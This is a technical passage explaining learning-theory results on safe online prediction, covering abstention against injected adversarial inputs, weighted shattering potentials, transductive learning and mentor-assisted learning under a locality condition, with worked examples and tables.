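The same problem arises if the learner gets all its examples first and must then classify new inputs without further help. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study learners that may reject an input instead of labelling it. They call the task "perfect learning" if the learner must never mislabel an input it accepts, and they measure success by coverage, the share of inputs the learner accepts.

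Their strategy accepts exactly the inputs outside the disagreement region, and they prove that no other strategy with zero error has higher coverage. For thresholds, its coverage averages at least 99.8% after 1,000 random examples. For intervals, its coverage is zero after 1,000 examples with label 0, so a hospital using the strategy would have to refer every new patient to the specialist.

El-Yaniv and Wiener show that coverage approaches 100% for finite classes as the number of examples grows, whatever the source. They also show that no such general guarantee exists for infinite classes. Their example uses linear classifiers, which divide the space with a flat boundary. For one unfavourable source, any learner that must not err has to reject every input.

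Linear classifiers can do better on other sources. If the inputs come from a mixture of finitely many Gaussian distributions, the size of the smallest subset that determines the version space grows only as a power of ln m, and coverage again approaches 100%. In *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012) use a reduction between selective classification and active learning to turn this coverage into large label savings. Linear classifiers, like intervals, have an infinite star number, so a class with an infinite star number can still be learned safely with few queries on some sources. For such a class, the learner needs a guarantee about the source or the true rule, which finite VC dimension does not provide.

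## A random stream with adversarial inputs mixed in

A threshold learner with a mentor can avoid every mistake with about 28 questions in a million rounds when inputs are random, but it may have to ask on every round when an adversary picks them. Many real streams mix random and adversarial inputs. For example, most trucks that reach the bridge might be ordinary traffic, while one haulier keeps sending trucks loaded close to the limit.

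*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* introduced a model of such mixtures in 2023. An adversary first fixes a source of random "clean" inputs and a true rule from the class. Each round then has three steps:

1. The adversary either inserts an input of its choice or lets a clean input arrive from the source. It decides before it sees the clean input.
2. The learner predicts 0 or 1, or abstains.
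3. The learner sees the true label, which is correct for inserted inputs too.

The adversary may insert any number of inputs anywhere in the random stream, whereas a "smoothed" adversary must add some randomness to each input. The learner never finds out which inputs were clean, meaning drawn from the random stream. Mistakes count on every round, but abstentions count only on rounds with clean inputs.

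If abstentions on inserted inputs counted as errors, no useful guarantee would be possible. The adversary could insert an input on every round, following the coin-flip sequence for thresholds, and force an expected total of at least T/2 mistakes and abstentions.

### Why VC dimension is enough here

The threshold learner that asks about every input in the gap between the known labels still makes no mistakes in this model. Inserted inputs can only narrow the gap, so the expected number of questions about clean inputs is still at most about 28 in a million rounds. The halving adversary can make the learner ask about every inserted input, but those questions don't count against the learner.

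For intervals, a learner that must never make a mistake has to abstain on every new input until it finds the interval. If one mistake is allowed, the learner can predict 0 until it sees a label of 1, then abstain only in the gaps around the two end points. It makes at most one mistake and abstains on about 53 clean inputs on average in a million rounds. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* gives a similar strategy for unions of intervals. That learner predicts the label of an input's two neighbours if they agree and abstains if they differ, so each mistake reveals an interval, or a gap between intervals, that it did not know about.

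The halving adversary soon confines the hypotheses' disagreement to a tiny interval of the line. In the injection model, the learner can abstain there with almost no penalty, because clean inputs rarely fall in that interval. It needs to guess only while the hypotheses still disagree about a noticeable share of clean inputs. Finite VC dimension limits how complicated that disagreement can be, and learning that a well-chosen guess was wrong removes much of it.

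### The weighted shattering potential

In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues turned this idea into a learner for any class with finite VC dimension d. Suppose first that the learner knows the source of clean inputs. For a version space V, let ρₖ(V) be the probability that V shatters k independent clean inputs. For k = 1, this is the probability that a clean input falls in the disagreement region. For k larger than d, it is zero. The weighted shattering potential combines these probabilities into one number:

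Θ(V) = 1 + b·ρ₁(V) + b²·ρ₂(V) + … + b^d·ρ_d(V).

The designer chooses the weight b, which sets the balance between mistakes and abstentions. When an input arrives, the learner calculates the potential that would remain if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If both are more than three quarters of the current potential, the learner abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger remaining potential.

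Each mistake shrinks the potential by at least a quarter. The learner predicts only if the smaller of the two remaining potentials is at most three quarters of the current one, and a wrong prediction means that the true label is the one with the smaller potential. At the start, the potential is at most (1 + b)^d. It never falls below 1, because the true rule is always in the version space. After M mistakes, (3/4)^M · (1 + b)^d must therefore still be at least 1, which gives

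M ≤ d · log(1 + b) / log(4/3).

The learner rarely abstains on clean inputs, for a different reason. If k clean inputs remain shattered whichever label a new input gets, V shatters those k inputs together with the new one. The potentials left by the two labels therefore sum to at most Θ(V) plus an extra term, which measures how often V shatters the new input along with clean ones. The learner abstains only if this extra term is more than half of Θ(V).

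For a clean new input, the extra term is at most Θ(V)/b on average. This is because the new input and k others make k + 1 clean inputs, and a shattered set of that size is weighted by one more factor of b in Θ(V) than in the extra term. By Markov's inequality, the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/b, so the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/b.

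With d = 1 and b = T = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, at most two clean abstentions. The bound on mistakes holds in every run, even if the adversary reacts to the learner.

For thresholds, the potential is 1 + b·g, where g is the probability that a clean input falls in the gap. An input in the gap splits g into two parts, and the rule lets the learner abstain only if g is below 1/b. With b = 1,000,000, the learner guesses until g falls below one in a million. An adversary that inserts midpoints can cause 20 mistakes before that, and two more are possible just afterward, for a total of 22.

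Intervals show how the learner handles a class for which asking about every doubtful input is hopeless. Suppose it has seen 1,000 clean inputs with label 0 and none with label 1. An interval could still fit around almost any new input, so ρ₁ is 1. But an interval can contain two new inputs only if both fall between the same neighbours, so ρ₂ is about 0.2%. With b = 1,000,000, the potential is about 2 billion. For a typical new input, label 0 would barely change the potential, while label 1 would reduce it about a thousandfold, to around 2 million. The learner therefore predicts 0 without asking, since a mistake would locate the interval and produce this large drop.

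The 2023 learner also used shattering probabilities, but only one at a time. It started with sets of size d and moved to smaller sets once the probability became low, so its allowance for mistakes reset at each size. This gave at most d² ln T mistakes and 6d expected clean abstentions. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 1,380 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions, compared with 480 and two for the weighted potential. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* corrects inaccuracies in the original proofs and extends the threshold result to noisy labels.

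### When the source is unknown

Few learners know the exact distribution of their clean inputs, and estimating it from past inputs is unsafe. For example, one could estimate ρ₁ by erasing each past input's label in turn and checking whether the other labels determine it. The label of one copy of an input determines the labels of the others, so an adversary can drive this estimate toward zero by inserting many copies, without changing the disagreement about clean inputs.

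Blanchard and colleagues therefore count sets of past inputs instead of estimating probabilities. A set counts if, after the learner erases the set's labels, the remaining labels still allow every labelling of the set. In the simplest version, each such set of size k adds b^k to the potential, with b now well below 1. The rule for abstaining stays the same.

For example, suppose this learner faces the class with one marked point, all inputs are different, and every label so far is 0. Any single past input could have been the marked one, so after n inputs the potential is 1 + nb. A label of 1 on the next input would determine the labels of all the others and reduce the potential to 1 + b. With b = 0.001, the learner asks about the first 335 inputs and then starts to call new inputs unmarked.

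This potential can grow, but each new input raises it by a factor of at most 1 + b. Mistakes can do little more than offset that growth, so there are at most about bT/log(4/3) of them. The bound on clean abstentions comes from replaying the same history with a different clean input last. Of the first i clean inputs, at most about 2d/b would make the learner abstain if they came last. Each is equally likely to come last, so the chance of abstaining on the i-th clean input is at most about 2d/(bi). With d = 1, b = 0.001 and a million rounds, the bounds are about 3,500 mistakes and 14,500 clean abstentions.

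A refinement that gives older inputs more weight removes a logarithmic factor from the abstention bound. For any a from 0 up to, but not including, 1, the learner can then achieve

mistakes of order T^a and clean abstentions of order d·T^(1−a).

Balancing the two gives a total of order √(dT). Earlier learners had worse rates or covered fewer classes. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee that covers every class with finite VC dimension, with T^(3a) mistakes and about d²·T^(1−a) clean abstentions. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) gave a better rate for half-planes, rules that divide a plane with a straight line. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d.

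| Work | Classes | Adversary may react to the learner | Balanced total | In a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* | VC dimension 1; boxes with sides parallel to the axes | yes | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Yu and Blanchard | all with finite VC dimension | no | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Edelman and Goel | half-planes | yes | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
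| Blanchard and colleagues | all with finite VC dimension | no | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

The replay argument fails if the adversary reacts to earlier clean inputs, because reordering those inputs would also change what the adversary inserts. Blanchard and colleagues obtain nearly the same trade-off against such an adversary for linear classifiers and other classes with enough structure. It is an open question whether the trade-off holds for every class with finite VC dimension.

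### Why the unknown source costs so much

No learner can improve the trade-off by more than a constant factor when the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. Edelman and Goel found the central construction for VC dimension 1. The inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each hypothesis gives label 1 to the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf.

Suppose there are a million rounds, divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and each node has 1,000 children. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the true path. Exactly one of that node's children is also on the path, so each block has one marked point hidden among 1,000 candidates. The next block moves one level down the path.

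Until the marked child appears, each child new to the learner has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of being the marked one. Predicting 0 is therefore wrong with at least that probability, and predicting 1 is even more likely to be wrong. An abstention counts against the learner only if the block is clean. The adversary picks one block at random to be clean and inserts the inputs of all the others. The learner can't tell the blocks apart, so an abstention counts with probability one in 1,000.

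Whatever the learner does, each such child adds at least a thousandth of a mistake or clean abstention to its expected total, which is more than 400 over a million rounds. A learner that knew the source would recognise the clean block and could abstain without penalty in the other 999 blocks.

Changing the number of blocks changes the balance between mistakes and clean abstentions. With 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and 10,000 children per node, the learner must make on the order of 100 mistakes or 10,000 clean abstentions. Yu and Blanchard prove the whole trade-off for VC dimension 1, and Blanchard and colleagues extend it to every d by running several trees side by side.

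### What this means for irreparable harm

Blanchard and colleagues motivate the model with speculative execution, in which a computer guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. A wrong guess wastes some computation, while an abstention only means waiting for the answer. Forty-eight wrong guesses in a million are negligible in this setting, but they would be unacceptable if each one caused a bridge to collapse.

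The number of mistakes falls slowly as b shrinks. The following table uses the bounds for d = 1, a known source and a million rounds. In the last column, each mistake is assumed to be fatal with probability 1%.

| Weight b | Mistakes, at most | Expected clean abstentions, at most | Chance of survival, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 48 | 2 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 200 | 72% |
| 200 | 18 | 10,000 | 83% |
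| 20 | 10 | 100,000 | 90% |
| just under 1/3 | 0 | no useful bound | 100% |

To rule out even one mistake, the bound on mistakes must be below one, which for d = 1 requires b to be less than 1/3. The bound on abstentions on clean inputs is then more than 6T, which guarantees nothing because there are only T rounds. Higher VC dimensions need an even smaller b.

For thresholds, this weakness comes from the general method. The learner that abstains throughout the gap makes no mistakes and about 28 clean abstentions. The weighted learner with b = 1,000,000 keeps its expected clean abstentions below one but can make 22 mistakes, which makes it a much worse choice if mistakes are fatal.

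The interval problem is hard even without adversarial inputs. Any learner that makes a sublinear number of queries will almost certainly fail on the narrow hidden interval in Plaut and colleagues' theorem, even if it knows that the inputs are uniform. The interval learner that errs at most once looks almost perfect in the injection model, but its one mistake could be on the patient who needed the emergency drug.

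The learner also has to find out about its mistakes. When the source is known, the algorithm of Blanchard and colleagues updates its version space only after a mistake, so it doesn't need to see the label after an abstention. If a mentor revealed labels only in answer to queries, the algorithm would never see the label after a mistake and so would never update.

Abstentions that carry no penalty in the model can also create a lot of work for people. Suppose the haulier's trucks make up half of a million rounds and follow the halving sequence. The learner that asks throughout the gap then makes 500,000 unpenalized queries about them, and the engineer has to answer every one. The number of queries is no longer sublinear in T. Yu and Blanchard suggest that an abstention could trigger human review or a conservative default. Stopping a doubtful truck is a reasonable default at the bridge, but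 there is no equivalent for the emergency drug, because giving it and withholding it can both kill.

The hospital and the bridge operator also can't easily tell whether the learner asks too often. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* points out that the learner cannot calculate its own abstention error, because nobody reveals which inputs were clean. A high rate of queries could mean that someone is probing the system or that the learner is too cautious about ordinary cases.

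### A learner that knows the inputs in advance

VC dimension also limits the mistakes of a learner that knows all its inputs in advance. Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour (1997) introduced this model in *Online Learning Versus Offline Learning*. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* gives the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule but has to predict which days will be busy enough to need extra passport officers.

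Thresholds can label a list of T different inputs in only T + 1 ways. The halving algorithm, run on these labellings, makes at most log₂(T + 1) mistakes, or 19 in a million rounds. The same method works for every class with finite VC dimension, because the number of possible labellings grows only as a power of T. Intervals can label a million inputs in about 500 billion ways, so the algorithm makes at most 38 mistakes.

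*A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* proves that the number of mistakes an adversary can force over T rounds grows in one of three ways. If the VC dimension is infinite, the adversary can force a mistake on every round. If the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of T. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the number stays bounded. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) settles how much the list can help the learner in the last case. The adversary can still force a number of mistakes at least on the order of the square root of the Littlestone dimension, and for some classes it can force no more than that.

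Imperfect forecasts of the inputs help less. Raman and Tewari restart the learner with a new list whenever a forecast is wrong, so each wrong forecast adds a logarithmic term to the mistake bound. They also show that this increase can be nearly unavoidable for thresholds. In 102,300 rounds with 99 wrong forecasts, an adversary can force about 500 expected mistakes, whereas a correct list would limit them to 16.

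If a learner must not make mistakes, even a perfect list may not reduce the number of questions it has to ask. In the sweep against the bridge learner, the learner would have to ask about every truck even if it knew all their weights from the start.

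## Thresholds when similar inputs carry similar risk

In the threshold problems so far, a mistake close to the cut-off was as dangerous as one far from it. Allowing a truck one gram over the bridge's limit to cross counted as much as allowing one ten tonnes over. The halving adversary depends on this, because nearly all its inputs lie extremely close to the cut-off. Suppose instead that a wrong decision near the cut-off is only slightly dangerous. The adversary can still make every prediction wrong, but a learner with a mentor can keep the total risk of its mistakes near zero while asking the mentor on a shrinking share of rounds.

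### The locality condition

Let μₜ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the learner takes action y on input x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action for x. Plaut and colleagues assume that there is a number L such that, for every round t and any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · |x − x′|.

Both terms on the left are chances of survival on input x, one with the mentor's action for x and the other with the mentor's action for x′. The condition limits their difference to L times the distance between x and x′. In the paper's X-ray example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably harmless too.

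The number L limits how steeply the risk can rise. Suppose we measure truck weights on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 50 tonnes. If L = 1, letting a truck cross at 500 kg over the limit adds at most 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, but if L = 100, it could make a collapse certain.

If the mentor always picks the safest action, the condition follows from the more familiar assumption of Lipschitz continuity, which means that the risk of any fixed action changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose the learner takes the action m(x′) on the input x. The risk of m(x′) is at most L·|x − x′| higher at x than at x′. At x′, m(x′) is at least as safe as m(x), because the mentor chose it there. The risk of m(x) is at most L·|x − x′| higher at x′ than at x. So m(x′) is at most 2L·|x − x′| riskier at x than m(x) is, and the condition holds with 2L in place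 of L.

For a threshold with cut-off c, inputs with the opposite label come as close to c as we like. A mistake on input x therefore adds a risk of at most

L · |x − c|.

Both actions must be equally safe at the cut-off. The bridge does not meet this condition if c is the exact load at which it breaks, because one more gram would bring it down. It can meet it if the chance of collapse rises gradually above the limit and stopping a truck just below the limit does equally little harm.

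### The halving adversary again

In round t of the halving game, the input is the midpoint of an interval of length 1/2^(t−1) that contains the cut-off. The cut-off is therefore at most 1/2^t away. If the learner is wrong on all T rounds, its mistakes add a total risk of at most

L · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2^T) < L.

The number of mistakes is still T and grows without limit, but their total risk doesn't. Here are the five mistakes from the earlier game, with the cut-off at 0.42 and L = 1:

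| Round | Input | Added risk, at most | Limit for any cut-off still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.018 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.40625 | 0.014 | 0.031 |

A total risk of up to L is far too high if L is 1, but almost all of it comes from the first few rounds. A learner that asks the mentor about the first ten inputs and guesses from then on adds a total risk of less than L/1,024. With L = 1, that is less than 0.1%, even if the learner goes on to make a million mistakes. Ten queries are also enough against the coin-tossing adversary, because its inputs approach the cut-off just as quickly. When every mistake carried the same risk, ten queries against that adversary prevented only five mistakes on average and hardly changed the learner's chance of survival.

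A learner that copies the label of the nearest earlier input can fail in the same harmless way. *Online Consistency of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* (2024) gives an example with the cut-off at 0 and inputs −1/3, 1/9, −1/27, …, where each input is −1/3 times the one before. The nearest earlier input is always the previous one, which lies on the other side of the cut-off, so the learner is wrong on every round after the first. Under locality, the total risk from these mistakes is at most L·(1/9 + 1/27 + …) = L/6, however long the sequence is.

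*Online nearest neighbor classification* (2023) shows that an adversary can keep the nearest-neighbour learner's regret from being sublinear if and only if inputs with different labels come arbitrarily close to each other. If some minimum distance separates them, the learner's regret is sublinear. Locality guarantees such a separation when wrong actions are certain to be fatal.

### When a wrong action is certainly fatal

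Suppose the mentor's action is always safe and the other action always causes a catastrophe. Take two inputs, x and x′, with different labels. The chance of survival at x is 1 with the mentor's action for x, and 0 with the mentor's action for x′. The locality condition then becomes 1 ≤ L·|x − x′|, or

|x − x′| ≥ 1/L.

Inputs on opposite sides of the cut-off must therefore lie at least 1/L apart.

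This makes the learner's task easy if it knows L. When an input arrives, the learner looks for an earlier query less than 1/L away. If it finds one, the two inputs must have the same label, so it copies the mentor's answer. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The learner never makes a mistake. Any two inputs it asks about are at least 1/L apart, so it asks about at most L + 1 inputs in the range from 0 to 1, whatever the horizon and the order of the inputs.

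For example, suppose every truck weighs either at most 20 tonnes or at least 30, and the bridge's limit lies between the two. The groups are 0.2 apart on a scale where 50 tonnes is 1, so the condition holds with L = 5. A learner that knows this, but not where the gap is, needs at most six queries.

Locality helps much less when L is large, because the number of queries grows with L, as it grew with the number of possible cut-offs without locality. In the earlier example with weights in steps of 50 kg, neighbouring weights are 0.001 apart. If every mistake is fatal and the limit could be at any step, L must be at least 1,000. The copying rule can then make about a thousand queries, about as many as the 999 that the enumeration algorithm needs without locality.

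If inputs can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, no finite L works, because some inputs on opposite sides of the cut-off are closer together than 1/L, however large L is. The proof that a learner with few queries almost certainly fails on a hidden interval assumes both that inputs form such a continuum and that every mistake is fatal. Locality rules out this combination. Under locality, mistakes can be fatal only where a gap separates inputs with different labels, and on a continuum the risk must fall to zero at the boundary.

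### Small risks, repeated many times

Risks that shrink near the cut-off can still add up. The halving adversary does little harm because it moves toward the cut-off so quickly, but another adversary can spend the rest of the game repeating an input on which the learner is wrong. This is possible because the learner sees labels only when it asks.

The simplest defence is a fixed grid that divides the range from 0 to 1 into g cells of equal width. The learner asks about the first input in each cell and copies that answer for every later input in the cell. It makes at most g queries, and each mistake adds a risk of at most L/g, because the copied answer comes from an input at most 1/g away.

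The trouble comes from the cell that contains the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off lies just above the left end of that cell. The adversary first sends an input at the left end, and the mentor answers 1. It then sends inputs from the right end, where the correct label is 0, for the rest of the game. The learner copies the 1 each time. Each mistake can add a risk of nearly L/g, so the total can reach about

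L · T / g.

For this to go to zero, g must grow faster than T, so the learner would need more cells than rounds. Suppose L = 1 and there are a million rounds and 31,600 cells. Each mistake then adds a risk of only about 0.003%, but the learner's chance of surviving all the rounds is about two in a hundred trillion.

Making the whole grid finer wastes queries, because only the cell containing the cut-off is dangerous. The learner doesn't know which cell that is, but it can track how often each cell receives an input. A wrong label can't do much harm in a cell that rarely receives one.

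### Splitting the busy buckets

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues for this problem uses cells of varying width, which they call buckets. Each bucket has a counter for the number of rounds in which the learner has used it. The designer chooses a number g, which sets both the width of the initial buckets, 1/g, and the limit on each counter, T/g. When an input arrives, the learner proceeds as follows:

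1. If no bucket contains the input yet, it creates one of width 1/g.
2. If the bucket contains no input that the learner has asked about, it asks the mentor and adds one to the counter.
3. If the bucket does contain such an input and the counter is below T/g, the learner copies the mentor's answer for that input and adds one to the counter.
4. If the counter has reached T/g, the learner replaces the bucket with its two halves, sets both counters to zero, and starts again with the half that contains the current input.

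Earlier answers remain valid after a split, so the learner doesn't need to ask again in a half that contains an input it has already asked about.

With L = 1, T = 1,000,000 and g about 31,600, the limit on each counter is about 32. Suppose the adversary repeats the attack that defeated the fixed grid, getting an answer of 1 at the left end of a bucket and then sending inputs from the right end. After about 31 mistakes, which together add a risk of about 0.1%, the bucket is full and splits. The right half contains no earlier query, so the learner asks, gets the answer 0, and makes no further mistakes there.

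The adversary can continue in the left half, where the learner still copies the 1. But inputs there are at most half as far from the cut-off, so the next 32 mistakes add only about 0.05%. After another split, the next 32 mistakes add about 0.025%. After 20 splits, the adversary has used about 660 rounds and the total added risk is just under 0.2%. Mistakes in the remaining 999,000 or so rounds can add only about two billionths more.

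### Why the bounds hold

The algorithm asks at most once per bucket, so the number of buckets limits the number of queries. Let D be the distance between the smallest and the largest input. At most gD + 2 initial buckets are needed to cover that range, including one that may stick out at each end. A split happens only after T/g rounds in the same bucket, and there are only T rounds, so there are at most g splits. Each split creates two buckets. The total is at most gD + 2 + 2g, which Plaut and colleagues round up to

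(D + 4) · g.

On the range from 0 to 1, this gives at most 5g queries. But a full bucket always contains an earlier query, which ends up in one of the two halves when the bucket is split. Only the other half can need a new query, so each split leads to at most one, and the limit drops to about 2g.

For the total risk, consider a bucket that contains inputs with only one label. Every answer the learner copies in it is correct. Mistakes can therefore happen only in a bucket where the label changes. For a threshold, there is at most one such bucket of each width: one of width 1/g, then one of its halves, then one of that half's halves, and so on. The learner uses each of them at most about T/g times, and a mistake in a bucket adds a risk of at most L times the bucket's width. The total is at most

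L · (T/g) · (1/g + 1/(2g) + 1/(4g) + …) = 2LT/g².

The widths form a geometric series, as the distances did in the halving game. In that game the series came from the adversary's choice of inputs, but here the learner produces it whatever inputs the adversary chooses, by narrowing any bucket that the learner uses too often.

Plaut and colleagues state the result for any rule that divides the line into at most K segments, each with a single label. They allow for K places where the label changes, although there are at most K − 1, and get

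regret ≤ 2LKT/g².

A threshold has two segments, so K = 2. The bound applies whether regret is the sum of the extra risks or the difference between the mentor's and the learner's chances of survival, because that difference is never larger than the sum.

They also bound a stricter measure, the logarithm of the ratio of the mentor's chance of survival to the learner's. A learner can't do well on this measure merely because the mentor is also likely to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's action always avoids catastrophe with probability at least μ₀, and g is at least 2L/μ₀, this measure is at most 4LKT/(μ₀g²). For a nearly perfect mentor, that is about twice the other bound.

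### A million rounds

With L = 1, K = 2, T = 1,000,000 and g about 31,600, the regret is at most 0.004, so the learner's chance of survival is at most 0.4 percentage points below the mentor's. The learner makes at most about 158,000 queries, or about 63,000 by the closer count. The table compares other values of g with a fixed grid of g cells. The risks in the second column are sums over all rounds, so they can exceed 1.

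| g | Total risk on a fixed grid, up to about | Regret with splitting, at most | Queries with splitting, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 50,000 |
| 31,600 | 32 | 0.004 | 158,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.0004 | 500,000 |

Doubling g doubles the limit on queries but divides the limit on regret by four. With the fixed grid, doubling g only halves the total risk, so the grid can never keep up as the horizon grows.

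In all these calculations, an adversary may know the algorithm, watch every action, and choose each input in response. It may change the risks from round to round, as long as they always satisfy the locality condition. The bounds hold in every run, not just on average. Without locality, a learner that asked on 158,000 of a million rounds would make at least 421,000 mistakes in expectation against a suitable coin-tossing sequence, and each could be fatal. The bucket learner may also make hundreds of thousands of mistakes, but nearly all of them must be almost harmless.

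g has to grow faster than √T for the regret to go to zero as the horizon grows, and more slowly than T for the share of rounds with a query to go to zero. The value 31,600 comes from g = T^(3/4), which meets both requirements. With this g and a trillion rounds, the regret is at most 0.000004, and the learner queries on at most 0.5% of rounds.

Plaut and colleagues explain in their later paper that regret goes to zero as a function of the horizon, not of the current round, so the risk already taken doesn't shrink as a run continues. A designer who plans for a longer run chooses a larger g, which makes the learner more careful from the start.

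### How steep the risk may be

Setting L = 1 favors the learner, because it assumes that a truck 5 tonnes over the bridge's limit adds at most a 10% risk. The bound on regret is proportional to L, so with L = 100, the bound for the same million rounds and 158,000 queries rises to 0.4. To bring it back down to 0.004, the designer has to make g ten times larger, which raises the limit on queries to 1.58 million. That is more than the number of rounds, so the learner could query in every round and still stay within the limit.

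A longer horizon solves this problem. With L = 100 and 100 million rounds, setting g to about 3.16 million again gives a regret of at most 0.004 with queries on at most about 16% of rounds. In general, if the risk is L times as steep, the learner needs a horizon L times as long for the same regret and share of queries. Over a fixed number of rounds, a steep risk can therefore leave the learner no better off than one that always asks.

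The algorithm doesn't use L, K, or the fact that the rule is a threshold, though the designer needs a rough idea of L's size to choose a suitable g. The algorithm does need each input's exact position on the line to assign it to a bucket. The strength of the guarantee depends on the distance measure for which the locality condition holds.

Plaut and colleagues present this result as proof that some classes, such as thresholds, are learnable with a mentor and locality but not in standard online learning. The bucket learner's guarantee depends on the number of places where the label changes, not on the Littlestone dimension. For intervals, which have at most three segments, its regret over the same million rounds is at most 0.006, even if an adversary picks every input and hides the interval inside a single bucket.

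## Locality with richer classes: when it is enough and when it is not

The bucket learner's guarantee gets weaker with every place where the correct label changes. A threshold has one such place and an interval has two, but a richer class may allow any number. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the class is unrestricted, then even with locality and a perfect mentor, any learner that makes a sublinear number of queries has worst-case regret that tends to 1 as the horizon grows. The inputs in their proof are independent and uniform on [0,1], and the learner fails even if it knows L and the whole list of inputs from the start.

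### A rule made of independent sections

Suppose a turbine has a damper with two settings, 0 and 1, and the wrong setting can shake the turbine apart. The right setting depends on the speed, which we measure on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale has f sections of equal width, each with its own right setting, and these settings follow no pattern. The mentor is an engineer who knows the right setting for every section.

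The proof fixes each section's right setting by tossing a fair coin. The right setting carries no risk. The wrong setting at speed x carries a risk of

L · (distance from x to the nearer end of its section).

The risk is therefore zero at both ends of each section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, so its graph across the whole scale has a sawtooth shape.

This risk satisfies the locality condition. If the other setting is right at some speed x′, then x′ lies in a different section from x, so it is at least as far from x as the nearer end of x's section. Because the risk is zero at both ends of every section, each section's coin can land either way regardless of the neighbouring coins.

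With one query, a learner finds out all it needs to know about one section but nothing about the others. If it makes at most g queries, it leaves at least f − g sections unqueried. It can only guess in those sections, and each guess is right with probability one half.

### Too many sections, or too few

It may seem best for the adversary to use as many sections as there are rounds, so that almost every input is new to the learner. But the mistakes then become too small to matter. With f = T, a mistake carries a risk of at most L/(2T). Even a learner that is wrong on every round survives with probability of at least

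(1 − L/(2T))^T ≈ e^(−L/2),

which is about 61% for L = 1. A learner that guesses does better still. It is wrong only half the time, and the average input lies halfway up a tooth, so it survives with probability of about 88%.

With too few sections, the learner simply asks once in each. The adversary needs a number in between.

With L = 1, a million rounds, 1,000 sections and 500 queries, each section receives about 1,000 inputs, and a mistake carries an average risk of 0.025%. The learner knows the right setting in 500 sections. It guesses wrong in about 250 of the other 500, which leads to about 250,000 mistakes. Their risks add up to about 62, so the learner's chance of survival is less than one in a trillion trillion, whereas the engineer would have survived with certainty.

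Plaut and colleagues prove a more cautious general bound. Apart from a tiny probability of an unusual run, the learner's chance of survival is at most

exp(−L·T·(f − g) / (128·f²)).

With the numbers above, this is e^(−3.9), or about 2%. The 128 comes from a series of deliberate underestimates:

- The learner guesses wrong in only a quarter of the unqueried sections, which makes 125.
- Only inputs in the middle half of a section count, where a mistake carries a risk of at least L/(4f), and only half the expected number of them arrive. That leaves 31,250 inputs.
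- The learner may switch between settings within a section, so it errs on only half of these inputs, or 15,625.

At 0.025% each, these mistakes add up to a risk of 3.9. The probability that a run violates one of the underestimates is about three in a hundred trillion.

In the following table, only the number of sections changes. There are still a million rounds and 500 queries. The last column is a direct estimate, not the cautious bound.

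| Sections | Inputs per section | Largest risk of one mistake | Chance of survival, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.05% | less than one in a trillion trillion |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005% | 0.0007% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.0005% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.00005% | 88% |

For a given number of queries g, the adversary does the most damage with about 2g sections. Half of all inputs then fall in unqueried sections, the learner is wrong on half of those, and the average risk is L/(8g), for a total of about

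L · T / (32g).

If g is sublinear in T, this total grows without limit. Even a learner that asks on 100,000 out of a million rounds has roughly a one-in-four chance of causing a catastrophe.

### The role of the VC dimension

The class shatters any set with one input from each section, because the coins can fall in any combination. It can't shatter a set with more inputs than there are sections, because two of the inputs would be in the same section and always share a label. The VC dimension therefore equals the number of sections. So do the Littlestone and KWIK dimensions, since a learner that asks once in each section never errs.

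If the number of sections stays fixed as the horizon grows, the learner succeeds because it learns the whole rule from 1,000 queries, a negligible share of a long run. The adversary can succeed only by adding sections as the horizon grows, and a class that allows this for every horizon has infinite VC dimension.

The hidden interval was the opposite case. Its VC dimension was only 2, but it had no locality, so the adversary needed only one unknown section. Here each mistake does almost no harm, and the adversary needs thousands of them in hundreds of unknown sections.

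### Smoothed inputs

With both locality and a restricted class, Plaut and colleagues get a positive result. A learner with a mentor can achieve subconstant regret with a sublinear number of queries in either of two cases:

- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, and an adversary picks the inputs.
- The class has finite VC dimension, and the inputs are smoothed.

Smoothed inputs lie between random and adversarial ones. In each round, the adversary picks a distribution, and the input is a random draw from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that it makes no region more than 1/σ times as likely as a fixed base distribution does. Suppose the base distribution is uniform. If σ = 1, every input is uniform. If σ = 0.01, the adversary can confine the next input to any 1% of the line and can choose a different 1% each round based on everything that has happened so far, but it cannot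 pick an exact point.

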